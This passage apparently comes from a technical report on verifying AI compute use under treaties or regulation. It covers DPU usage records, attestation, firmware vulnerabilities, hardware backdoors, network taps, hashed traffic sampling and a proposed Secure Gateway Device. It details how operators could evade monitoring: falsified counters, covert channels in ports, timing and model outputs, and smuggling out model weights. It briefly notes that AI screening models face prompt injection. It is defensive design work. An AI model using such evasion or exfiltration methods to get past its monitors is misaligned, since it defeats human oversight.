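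They expected a deployable demonstration to take about three years. When they published, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete backward pass in the accelerators' own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. They call producing one the riskiest step because failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Proofs of inference are further along. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a claimed speed of 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a 31-billion-parameter model, but the developers had not published enough detail for outsiders to assess the proofs' security.

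The training proposal does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several sites or traffic on NVLink. It therefore excludes much of current frontier training, including models built like DeepSeek-R1. It also applies only to runs that the operator declares, so the verifier would still need an inventory and an account of chip time to rule out undeclared runs.

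## Whether the counters can be trusted

A zero-knowledge proof about server 17's traffic relies on totals that the server's adapter measured. If the server sends 7.2 terabytes in an hour but the adapter counts only 14.4 gigabytes, the adapter will sign the smaller figure, and the operator can then produce a valid proof that the server stayed under its limit. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the counter is accurate, and how strong that evidence must be depends on who would gain from a false count and how much of the equipment they control.

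### Who might falsify a record

A company that reports to a domestic regulator controls the servers, the adapters and the building. But its employees can inform on it, the regulator can search the premises and impose fines, and the adapter's manufacturer usually has no reason to help it cheat. Ansari, who distinguishes commercial actors from non-state groups and nation states, thinks regulators could soon adapt the counters already built into accelerators for domestic rules, as long as cloud companies cooperate. Those counters are weak against a determined cheat, because manufacturers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

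A cloud customer controls only the software on a rented server. The cloud company keeps control of the adapter and could report on the customer's use. DPUs suit this setting well because, as *SADRA* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to memory across a data centre, explains, an adapter can keep its security functions out of reach of the server's software. The software can make requests but can't skip the checks. This protection assumes that the building's owner is trusted, even if the server isn't.

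When rival states verify each other's computing, the operator may be a government working with all its domestic companies. It controls the building and the staff, and it can spend years studying identical adapters in its own laboratories. The verifier can't prosecute anyone, and the adapter's manufacturer may answer to one of the two governments.

### When cheating stops paying

In all three settings, a cheat normally wants to go on looking compliant, so the covert-adversary model applies:

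probability of detection × loss from exposure > gain from cheating

Suppose an operator would gain 100 units from a secret training run and lose 1,000 if it were exposed. To deter the run, the verifier needs a better than 10 per cent chance of catching it. Seal inspections would catch the run 5 per cent of the time, firmware checks 4 per cent and power readings 3 per cent. None of these is enough alone, but if they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97), or 11.5 per cent. The operator's expected loss is then 115 units, which is more than the run is worth.

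That margin would disappear if the operator could pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, because its expected loss would fall to 58 units, less than its gain from the run. The calculation also overstates the risk to the operator if one flaw disables several checks together. Cankaya points out that an operator can rehearse on a replica of the verification equipment and use only methods that have worked reliably there, though it would still have to defeat every layer at once on each attempt. Nobody can measure the gain in advance, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage from one secret run might accept almost any risk.

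The threat model doesn't cover an operator that no longer cares about being exposed, which Petrie and Aarne call an overt adversary. They consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking past use. A promise about future use also requires hardware that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the monitor. Usage records describe the past, so evidence of tampering is enough for them if the verifier finds it early enough to respond.

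### Traffic that avoids the adapter

Even an accurate counter misses traffic that takes another route, such as NVLink, the management network or an unlisted adapter. The verifier may find an unlisted adapter by comparing neighbouring servers' records, but would have to look for other signs of NVLink traffic, such as power use.

Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate an accelerator from a monitor added after manufacture than from one built into the chip. An adapter-based monitor has this weakness. The remedy is mostly physical security. Cankaya would have the verifier continuously watch the building's perimeter, the cables of its own monitoring equipment, and who enters and which devices they touch. Sensors would also monitor the servers for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, but would send the verifier only an alarm so that it couldn't use them to spy.

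A genuine adapter could also be in the wrong place. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes that attestation for protected processors certifies the processor model and the software it started with, but not where the processor is. Adapter attestation has the same limitation, so a record from adapter 17 doesn't prove that the adapter is in server 17. Inspectors would need to match the two in person and put a seal across the connection.

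### A server that can reconfigure its adapter

BlueField adapters trust the server by default. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes:

- In DPU Mode, the default for DPUs, the adapter's own processor manages the traffic, but the server's administrator can still update the adapter's firmware or change its mode.
- In NIC Mode, a BlueField-3 turns its own processor off and works as an ordinary network adapter. BlueField-3 SuperNICs ship in this mode, so a record-keeping program would have no processor to run on until someone changed it.
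- In Zero Trust Mode, a restricted form of DPU Mode, the adapter can stop the server from installing firmware, taking over a port or reading the hardware counters.

A usage record would need at least Zero Trust Mode. Administrators can set its restrictions one by one, so the verifier would have to confirm each of them. The data centre's administrator can also turn the mode off, so it doesn't restrain the operator.

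Reconfiguration should leave some evidence. NVIDIA calls for a reset when the mode changes, and the reset would appear in the chain of records as a restart. If the designer included the mode among the attested settings, the verifier's next challenge would reveal the change. A switch to NIC Mode would also be visible because the records would stop.

The tool that applies these restrictions, described in NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, supports only BlueField devices. The ConnectX adapters, which carry most of the traffic between accelerators, would need some other protection. BlueField Astra, which lets the DPU manage these adapters, might provide it.

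The protections on an adapter's configuration can have flaws. In September 2025 NVIDIA released a patch for BlueField's management interface. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the flaw could let an attacker with local access change the configuration because the adapter checked authorisation incorrectly. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous of the flaws disclosed that month and said attackers could manipulate data, though nobody had reported an attack. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-0106 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in how BlueField handled privileges, which could also have led to data tampering.

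### Flawed or replaced firmware

Measured boot should expose replaced firmware, because a different program has a different hash. Flaws in approved firmware are a harder problem, because an attacker may use them to take control after the adapter has measured the firmware. The hash would still be correct, so the attestation would look normal while the adapter signed false totals.

This is a practical concern for current adapters, because NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in July 2026, each rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one that affects both BlueField and ConnectX. It might let a user with access to a virtual function, the share of an adapter assigned to one virtual machine, run code on the device. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's notice of a nearly identical flaw,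 which affected all general BlueField releases before version 46.3008. NVIDIA's rating assumed an attacker with low privileges and no help from another user. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* places the third flaw in the part of BlueField-3 that presents virtual devices to the server.

None of these notices mentions traffic counters. But code running on the adapter might be able to change a total before the adapter signs it, and a designer would have to assume it could until someone showed otherwise. The flaws are a particular problem in the cloud, where the adapter's main advantage is its isolation from the customer's software.

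Patches do not reach all adapters at the same time. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates one set of fixes to 28 July. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covered a different flaw, which also allowed code execution, on 21 October 2025, but Dell's *DSA-2026-121*, with the fix for Dell's own servers, did not appear until March 2026. For more than four months, a verifier receiving records from those servers would have had to either accept figures from firmware with a known flaw or do without them. Attestation helps because the firmware hash in each record shows which adapters still run the old version. Neighbouring servers and switches might also have counted traffic that a compromised adapter left out.

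Open firmware would let the parties look for flaws before approving a version. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, stresses that a hash only identifies a program. A verifier without the code can tell which program is running, but not what it does. If the manufacturer publishes the source code and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code always compiles to the same file, the verifier can compile the code and check that its hash matches that of the running firmware.

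Publishing only the compiled file is much less useful than publishing the source code as well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who works with protected processors, gives the example of Google, which publishes the start-up firmware for some of its protected virtual machines but not the source code. Outsiders can confirm which file is running, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

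For manufacturers that refuse to publish, Imamura proposes doing the work inside a protected processor:

1. One program compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished firmware.
2. Another program tests the same source and signs the results together with the source's hash.
3. The verifier checks that the two source hashes match and that the adapter is running the finished firmware.

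The verifier learns the test results without seeing any code. A manufacturer could run many tests and present only the favourable ones, so the parties would have to choose the tests in advance. Imamura's prototype scans programs written in Python, which is very different from auditing adapter firmware. The method also relies on the attestation of the processor that runs the tests, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator should have that machine in its own building.

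Even a complete review can miss subtle memory errors, and a reproducible build can't show that the chip executes the code faithfully.

### Stolen signing keys

Someone who extracts an adapter's secret key can use any computer to sign false totals as that adapter. If the real adapter is still sending records, the verifier may detect the theft when it receives two different records with the same sequence number. An operator that extracts the key from its own adapter can avoid this by discarding the genuine records. The verifier then receives an unbroken chain of records with valid signatures, and only evidence from outside the adapter can contradict them.

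Giving each adapter a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key. A training run on 128 of the hall's 512 servers uses 1,152 of its 4,608 adapters, and the operator would need to falsify the records of most of those 1,152 to make the totals agree. Regularly replacing record keys would help if the thief had only a copy of the old key, but not if the thief could still control the adapter or use its permanent identity key to certify a new record key.

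A stolen manufacturer's key would be far worse, because its holder could certify any number of adapters that don't exist. The verifier could detect this only by checking each device's key against the factory's list, or by finding that no such adapter was in the building.

### Physical tampering

Research published in 2025 and 2026, including Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, showed that physical access can defeat attestation in commercial trusted processors. A verifier therefore has little reason to accept a valid attestation as proof that nobody has tampered with the machine. The findings concern server processors and don't establish that a DPU's key is equally exposed. A treaty would need separate tests of the adapters, by people with the skills and budget of a state.

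Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, and the essay on physical integrity explains that software updates can't remove the underlying weakness. The cloud company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, states that the design treats this software as untrusted but assumes the company won't attack the chips physically.

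One response, proposed in *TEE Anchor* (2026), is for a reputable organisation that manages the hardware to vouch for each machine, on the assumption that attackers can't enter its buildings. Intel has published a standard for similar endorsements. Such endorsements could work well for a cloud customer's records, since the customer has no access to the building. They don't help with a treaty in which the organisation vouching for the adapters is the one under suspicion.

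The verifier would need its own evidence of custody. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened an enclosure but doesn't stop them. Ansari argues that detecting tampering, rather than preventing it, is the right standard for governance hardware, as it is for international nuclear inspectors, because nobody can promise hardware that resists every attack. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the unsolved problems. Cankaya regards seals as a useful extra layer and expects that cameras, sensors or vetted guards of diverse backgrounds will have to watch the equipment for the foreseeable future.

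Seals also break for ordinary reasons. If 2 per cent of 100,000 adapters failed each year, technicians would break 2,000 seals during repairs, or five or six a day. The parties would need a rule for recording each repair and keeping the old adapter so that inspectors could examine it.

Random inspection works well against large-scale tampering, even if each inspection is unreliable. Suppose the operator has altered a quarter of the hall's adapters, and inspectors recognise an altered adapter only half the time they examine one. Each random check has a 12.5 per cent chance of finding one. The chance of finding at least one is about 74 per cent with ten checks and 93 per cent with 20. If inspectors can't recognise the alteration, more checks won't help.

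### Backdoors from design or manufacture

A hidden change inside the chip could make an adapter undercount when it received a secret signal. The adapter would still have the right key, approved firmware and an unbroken seal. The change might leave no evidence until someone used it, and even then the only evidence might be a mismatch between the adapter's counts and those from other equipment.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Drawing on that survey, Cankaya and colleagues list three ways someone could secretly tamper with a chip: hiding a change in a design block bought from another company, making tiny alterations to the chip's material, or substituting a different piece of silicon in the package. A software update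 can't repair any of these after the chip is installed.

The usual checks on an adapter's chip each cover only part of the problem. Functional tests show that the chip does what its designers intended, but can't show that it does nothing else. Comparing the finished chip with its design misses anything malicious already in the design. Detailed examination under a microscope generally destroys the chip, so it provides evidence only about the sampled chips, not the ones installed in servers.

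Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral third-party authorities and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets. An adapter that signs treaty evidence would presumably need the strictest checks. That could still be cheaper than checking every accelerator as strictly, particularly if a small separate chip did the counting and signing.

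The manufacturer could also undermine attestation without altering any adapter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that the design of attestation for protected processors does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake device. A domestic regulator might reasonably dismiss this possibility, but a rival state would not. China, for example, would worry about undercounting if an American company used American adapters, and more about spying if a Chinese company used them.

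Such distrust already affects the market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, suggests that concern over monitoring features could drive foreign buyers away from American chips, and cites the controversy over NVIDIA's H20 chip in China as an early example. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about AI treaties, says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted, despite decades of arms-control talks. Each country did trust its own chips, and Cankaya and colleagues build on this by using optical splitters, which remove the need for a shared trusted chip.

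Adapters from two suppliers offer some of the same benefit. Suppose half the servers in the hall have adapters from supplier A and half from supplier B, and the suppliers are in rival countries. If server 17 has A's adapter and server 18 has B's, a backdoor in A's would make their totals disagree. About half of the possible pairs of servers (65,536 of 130,816) would combine the two suppliers. An operator could keep a forbidden job on servers with the same brand of adapter, so the verifier would want to mix brands within every group of servers that normally work together.

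This method requires both suppliers' adapters to work well on the same network and count packets the same way. It fails if both suppliers bought the compromised part from the same source.

### Comparing adapters with other equipment

The network switch also counts the same traffic. If server 17's adapter reports 14.4 gigabytes for an hour and the switch port at the other end of its cable reports 7.2 terabytes, at least one of them is wrong. The operator owns the switch too, but would have to make both false counts agree. The check is weaker if one company made both devices, because they may share code, components or a backdoor. The switch would also need to attest its firmware and sign its readings, or the operator could edit them.

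Power readings are more independent because a meter doesn't have to handle any network data. Suppose a hall has 512 servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts when busy and 2.5 when idle. If the records show 128 servers idle for a day but the hall's meter reads as if all 512 were busy, the difference is 960 kilowatts, or 19 per cent of the hall's maximum of 5.12 megawatts, which a verifier could hardly miss. One server wrongly reported as idle would add only 7.5 kilowatts, or 0.15 per cent, and ordinary variation in cooling could hide it.

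A busy server's adapter can also carry little traffic for legitimate reasons, such as when inference stays on NVLink. Power use is good evidence that accelerators were working when the operator said they were off, but Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Readings from a meter that the verifier supplies and seals would be much more convincing than the operator's own, though the meter would also need protection from tampering.

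### Telling a fault from a fraud

Most mismatches in a large system will come from faults. If each of 100,000 adapters has a one in 10,000 chance of producing an unexplained mismatch on any day, the verifier will see about ten a day from honest operators. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. But if the verifier ignores mismatches, a cheat can blame them on faults, and that excuse is what made the secret run profitable in the earlier calculation.

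The same evidence often fits both explanations:

| What the verifier finds | Possible fault | Possible fraud | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Power cut or failed storage | The operator withheld them | Compare the gap with restart records and power readings |
| Adapter total far below the switch's | Faulty counter or different counting rules | Altered adapter | Send a known amount of traffic through both |
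| Unapproved firmware hash | Urgent security patch | Firmware that undercounts | Compile the declared source and compare hashes |
| Broken seal | Routine repair | Someone opened the adapter | Check the repair log and camera footage, then examine the adapter |

Patterns of errors are more informative than single errors. Random faults should be scattered across the hall and should make totals too high about as often as too low. If 20 independent faults were each equally likely to cause an overcount or an undercount, the chance of all 20 being undercounts would be about one in a million. But faults may not be independent, since a firmware bug that skips certain packets would make every affected adapter undercount. Such a bug should also affect adapters with the same firmware in other data centres, including the verifier's own test machines, while fraud is more likely to appear only where it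 would help hide a job.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before using it, so that they know which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a procedure that demands more disclosure at each stage and ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. For usage records, it might work like this:

1. The operator preserves the adapter, its logs and any detailed records, and has a week to explain the mismatch.
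2. If the explanation is inadequate, the operator reveals the hidden totals for the affected servers and hours only.
3. Both sides test the adapter together with known traffic.
4. Inspectors examine the servers and cables, and a secure facility checks the operator's job records for those hours.

A joint test can confirm a fault if the adapter repeatedly makes the same mistake, but correct counts don't clear the adapter, because a backdoor might stay inactive during the test. Time limits matter because evidence disappears and a hidden training run may continue while the parties argue, but the operator needs enough time to investigate. An amendment on chip security proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026, which covers evidence of tampering, also allows "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism.

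Some cases will remain unresolved despite Cankaya's hope for a definite finding. The parties could agree in advance to count unexplained hours as full use of the server. Under a machine-hour cap, the operator would then gain nothing by blaming a malfunction. This rule is harder to apply to a ban on training, but the parties could set a yearly allowance of unexplained time and treat any excess as a breach.

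If each server lost five minutes of records a month, the hall would lose 512 machine-hours a year. An allowance of 8,700 machine-hours would leave a wide margin for larger losses, and it is only 1 per cent of what is needed to reach the European threshold. The parties would have to set the allowance per operator rather than per hall, because an operator with 100 halls could otherwise combine its allowances into a complete training run that reaches the threshold.

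## Adding fingerprints of the traffic itself

Suppose server 17 spends one hour writing recipes and the next writing fraudulent emails, using the same model and producing the same number of tokens. It sends 14.4 gigabytes each time, so the two usage records differ only in their times and record numbers. Even if every counter is accurate, the verifier can't tell from the records when the server broke the rules.

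The main objection to summary records comes from Cankaya, who argues that totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the share of computing spent on inference, are not enough to catch covert development or deployment of AI. The hardest violation to catch, in Cankaya's view, is an approved model doing banned work. A system that could catch this by repeating the computation could also catch unapproved models and hidden training runs, so Cankaya asks for evidence of every workload.

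### The case for starting with totals

Totals can still test coarse rules, such as a ban on large training runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks, with no spending on hardware. A company could start reporting voluntarily, and a regulator could later make the reports compulsory and check them. People without a technical background can understand the method, and it doesn't interfere with stronger checks.

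This is the easily falsified software from the Azure test. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that weakness for building confidence within one country but want more secure versions for anything beyond that. Adapter records would be harder to falsify but take longer to deploy.

Totals have another advantage that the objection overlooks, which is that the operator doesn't have to keep a copy of everything its customers write.

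### From packets to hashes

The richer alternative uses a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link. In Cankaya's design, taps cover every link between a group of servers and the outside world, and capture works as follows:

1. The tap gathers packets into groups and hashes the contents of each group.
2. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a fibre that the operator can also read.
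3. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the contents, or whatever it needs to reproduce them, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which requests.

The hashes serve as commitments to the traffic. The tap doesn't add timestamps, since their last digits could hide a message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive.

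A group of packets often contains parts of several replies. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of one hash for every 150 packets, with one token in each packet. If a 120-token reply goes out first and a 70-token reply follows, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. An operator asked to explain that hash would have to produce both.

Groups also have to be large enough that the verifier can't guess their contents. If each hash covered only one token and the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary in advance and read every reply by looking up its hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try every sequence of just under four tokens in a month, or about seven tokens if it tried only likely continuations. They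 recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 packets together.

Hashing doesn't hide the volume of traffic. If each hash covers 100 packets, the verifier can count the hashes and estimate how busy the service is, much as it could from a usage record. One hash per fixed period would hide the volume, but the operator would have to produce far more data to explain a hash from a busy period.

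In practice, fingerprints differ from usage records most in how much storage they need. For 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The operator would store up to 1,260 petabytes of contents, on disks costing about €22.5 million. The researchers expect the disks to make up less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

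These figures are deliberately pessimistic. They assume one hash and 200 bytes of packaging for every token. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the hashes to 2 petabytes. Storing only the tokens, at two bytes each, would cut the contents to 12.6 petabytes, but the operator would then have to recreate the packaging exactly, because a single wrong byte changes the hash. Either way, the archive would hold every conversation, which would make it a target for thieves and might conflict with laws on keeping personal data.

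### Opening a sample

The verifier can challenge any stored hash later. Cankaya would do the checking in a sealed facility inside the operator's own data centre, so that the contents never leave the building:

1. The verifier chooses hashes at random and sends the list in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching contents, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work.
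3. Several independent computers hash the contents and compare the results with the hashes the verifier holds.
4. Each computer runs the declared model on the same input and compares the output with the recorded one.
5. Each computer checks the work against the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
6. If all the computers reach the same verdict, the facility releases it to both sides.

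If all the challenged hashes pass, the verifier learns little more than that. If the operator can't produce contents that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the contents match but the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree with each other, and no verdict leaves the facility in the meantime.

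Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers with different hardware and software: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The whole facility might fill only three racks. It would need stricter protection than the main servers, because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's secrets and even a leak of a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit each time it produced a result that differed from the others, so the parties would have to limit how many such faults they tolerate.

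The verifier doesn't have to trust the fast accelerators that rerun the work. A small trusted computer can give an accelerator the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed output. A compromised accelerator then can't copy that output, and can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

Exact reruns are difficult because accelerators round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different token. Cankaya says exact reruns are possible if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding in software for a model with four billion parameters, but hasn't optimised the program for speed.

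Checking which model ran is mechanical, but deciding whether a reply assists fraud takes judgement. Cankaya expects AI models to do much of this screening. These models would need to resist prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate a model that reads it, and Cankaya lists resisting it among the unsolved problems. The delay between capture and checking helps the verifier, which can screen old records again with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate checks that nobody has written yet.

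Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility, but Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature.

### How many samples are enough

Random challenges follow the same formula as the search for unlisted adapters. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier opens k of them at random, then:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 per cent of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.041, so the verifier detects the misreporting with a probability of about 96 per cent, as they report.

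The number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. With one hash per token, the 100,000-accelerator cluster would generate about 17 trillion hashes a day, and 3,200 random challenges would still be enough. If each challenge meant rerunning a 500-token reply, the facility would have to process 1.6 million tokens, which the cluster produces in less than a hundredth of a second.

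The formula applies only if every false record the verifier opens fails the checks. If only half of them failed, the probability of detection in this example would fall to about 80 per cent.

A serious violation may also involve very little traffic. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and sends out its weights, 1.342 terabytes, disguised as ordinary replies. The cluster sends about 3,460 terabytes a day, so the weights are 0.04 per cent of one day's traffic. If every hash covers the same number of bytes, 3,200 challenges that day would catch the transfer about 71 per cent of the time. Spreading the transfer over a month wouldn't help the operator if the verifier made 3,200 challenges every day. A 71 per cent chance of exposure would probably deter a covert adversary.

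The operator could instead leave the weights inside the data centre and use the model there. Random challenges to outgoing traffic can't detect work whose results never leave, so the verifier would still need to account for chip time.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A tap at the edge of a data centre must satisfy two parties who each suspect the other of tampering with it. The June 2026 version of the paper by Cankaya and colleagues specifies a Secure Gateway Device for this position. The device sits on the north-south links, typically just after the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and before the network that distributes it to servers. All other routes out of the building must be closed.

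The device hashes the contents of packets, but hashing isn't enough for the headers, because some header fields have no correct value that a verifier could check afterwards. When a server opens a connection, for example, it normally picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and an operator could use that choice to send nearly 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, this would leak about 160 megabytes a day. The device therefore rewrites these fields. It sets padding to zeros, replaces port numbers with random ones, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.

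If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the operator and the verifier generate them jointly. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The device prepares these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

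The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets for a short time, such as 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The parties also need to know that the device behaves correctly. As the previous section explained, proving that a chip has no backdoor may be impossible between rival states. This design avoids that problem by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that splitters contain no transistors or firmware, which makes them much easier to inspect than a processor.

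The splitters let each side check the other's processors:

- The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that they contain no secrets.
- The operator supplies a processor that resends the hashes at regular times, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator didn't alter them.
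- Both sides receive copies of the rewritten packets and check that the device used the agreed random numbers.

No chip has to be trusted by both sides, although each side still has to trust its own.

The Secure Gateway Device is a specification, and nobody is known to have built one. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, but their 100,000-accelerator example needs about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that hardware can close this gap because other researchers have built devices that rewrite headers at 100 gigabits a second. They expect the parts for a demonstration to cost less than the labor to build it.

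The design depends on guards and sensors to ensure that data can enter or leave only through the device, and not by radio or through the power lines. It also requires the operator to keep all the hashed contents for as long as the treaty requires. The estimates assume a data centre that mainly answers text requests from outside customers.

Even with all this in place, the operator could hide messages in the model's replies. If reruns are slightly inexact, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which the operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every reply, but it shows why exact reruns matter so much. An operator that encoded messages in fake hardware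 failures could send only about a kilobit a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

The device also does little about incoming messages. Customers' prompts can contain anything, so an operator could hide instructions to its servers in them. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the device prevents the results of secret work from leaving but does not directly prevent the work itself.

### What taps would cost

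In April 2026, Cankaya estimated the cost of parts for tapping different links. Boundary traffic is cheap to tap because there is so little of it. A unit of 256 accelerators serving text exchanges less than 1 gigabit a second with the outside world, so 200,000 accelerators need about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much traffic, which would require about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture) and 300 transceivers (which convert between light and electrical signals). These parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of Epoch AI's $9.3 billion estimate for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size.

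Taps on internal traffic would cost more. For the optical links between accelerators, they would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent as much as the data centre. A unit of 256 accelerators can exchange about 205 terabits a second with other units, far too much to store. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA, so the operator couldn't predict which data the FPGA would capture. At a sampling rate of 0.01 per cent, this would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's $12 million price. The higher figures in the range are for taps deeper inside the unit.

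For storage links, Cankaya gives 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in one place and 0.6 to 0.75 per cent in another. The listed parts total $35,000 to $60,000 per unit, which supports the lower range. The higher range is closer to the cost when the operator must also replace transceivers.

Several uncertainties could raise these costs or rule out some of the taps:

- **Signal strength.** A splitter that diverts 10 per cent of the light leaves less for the working link. Data from Meta's data centres suggest that some links have little light to spare, so splitters could cause more failures in training runs.
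- **Copper cables.** NVLink connections inside a rack use copper, which a passive splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects a copper tap to need the manufacturer's help and at least a year before production could start.
- **Supply.** At one optical switch per 256 accelerators, a world stock of 100 million would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023.
- **Real traffic.** Cankaya had no data on what actually crosses the boundary of an AI data centre, and so could only guess how much an operator could hide there.

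The estimates also leave out physical security. Guarding every cable and entrance against a state could easily cost more than the taps.

### Three ways to collect the evidence

A DPU could hash traffic as well as count it. In their proposal for proving training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have either a DPU or a tap do the hashing. With a DPU, the verifier would not have to install another device on every link, but a compromised DPU could leave the same packets out of both its count and its hashes. A tap containing the verifier's own processor could expose the omission. Hashing at full speed is also demanding, and Cankaya expects that on storage links a programmable adapter would have to pass the work to specialised hashing chips or FPGAs.

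The table compares the three options. The storage figures cover one year. The figure in the first column is for 100,000 adapters sending one-minute records, and those in the other two are for 100,000 accelerators serving text.

| | DPU totals | DPU hashes | Separate taps at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules testable | Limits on training, cluster size and machine-hours | Also which models ran and for what use, if a sealed facility reruns samples | The same, for work whose inputs and results cross the boundary |
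| Secrets exposed to the verifier | Clues to model growth, research schedules and demand | Traffic volume, plus verdicts on samples | Traffic volume, plus verdicts on samples |
| Trust required | The adapter's counters, firmware and key | The adapter and the sealed facility | Splitters, building security and the sealed facility, but no shared chip |
| Storage | 13.5 terabytes | 2 to 200 petabytes of hashes and up to 1,260 petabytes of contents | The same |
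| Readiness | Counters exist, but no complete system of signed records | No complete system, and fast links may need extra chips | Specified and simulated, with early prototypes of simpler taps |

The prototypes in the last column come from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that both used physical taps.

Totals would still be useful to a verifier that had hashes. If server 17's adapter counted 14.4 gigabytes in an hour, the contents the operator declares for that hour should add up to the same amount, after allowing for headers and retransmissions. If they fell short, the verifier could challenge that hour first.

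Totals could also fill a gap while the parties install taps. For a worldwide treaty, Cankaya would tap the boundary first, then storage links over several months to a year, and the links between accelerators over several years. During that time, adapter records might be the verifier's only regular evidence about east-west traffic, which never reaches a tap at the boundary.
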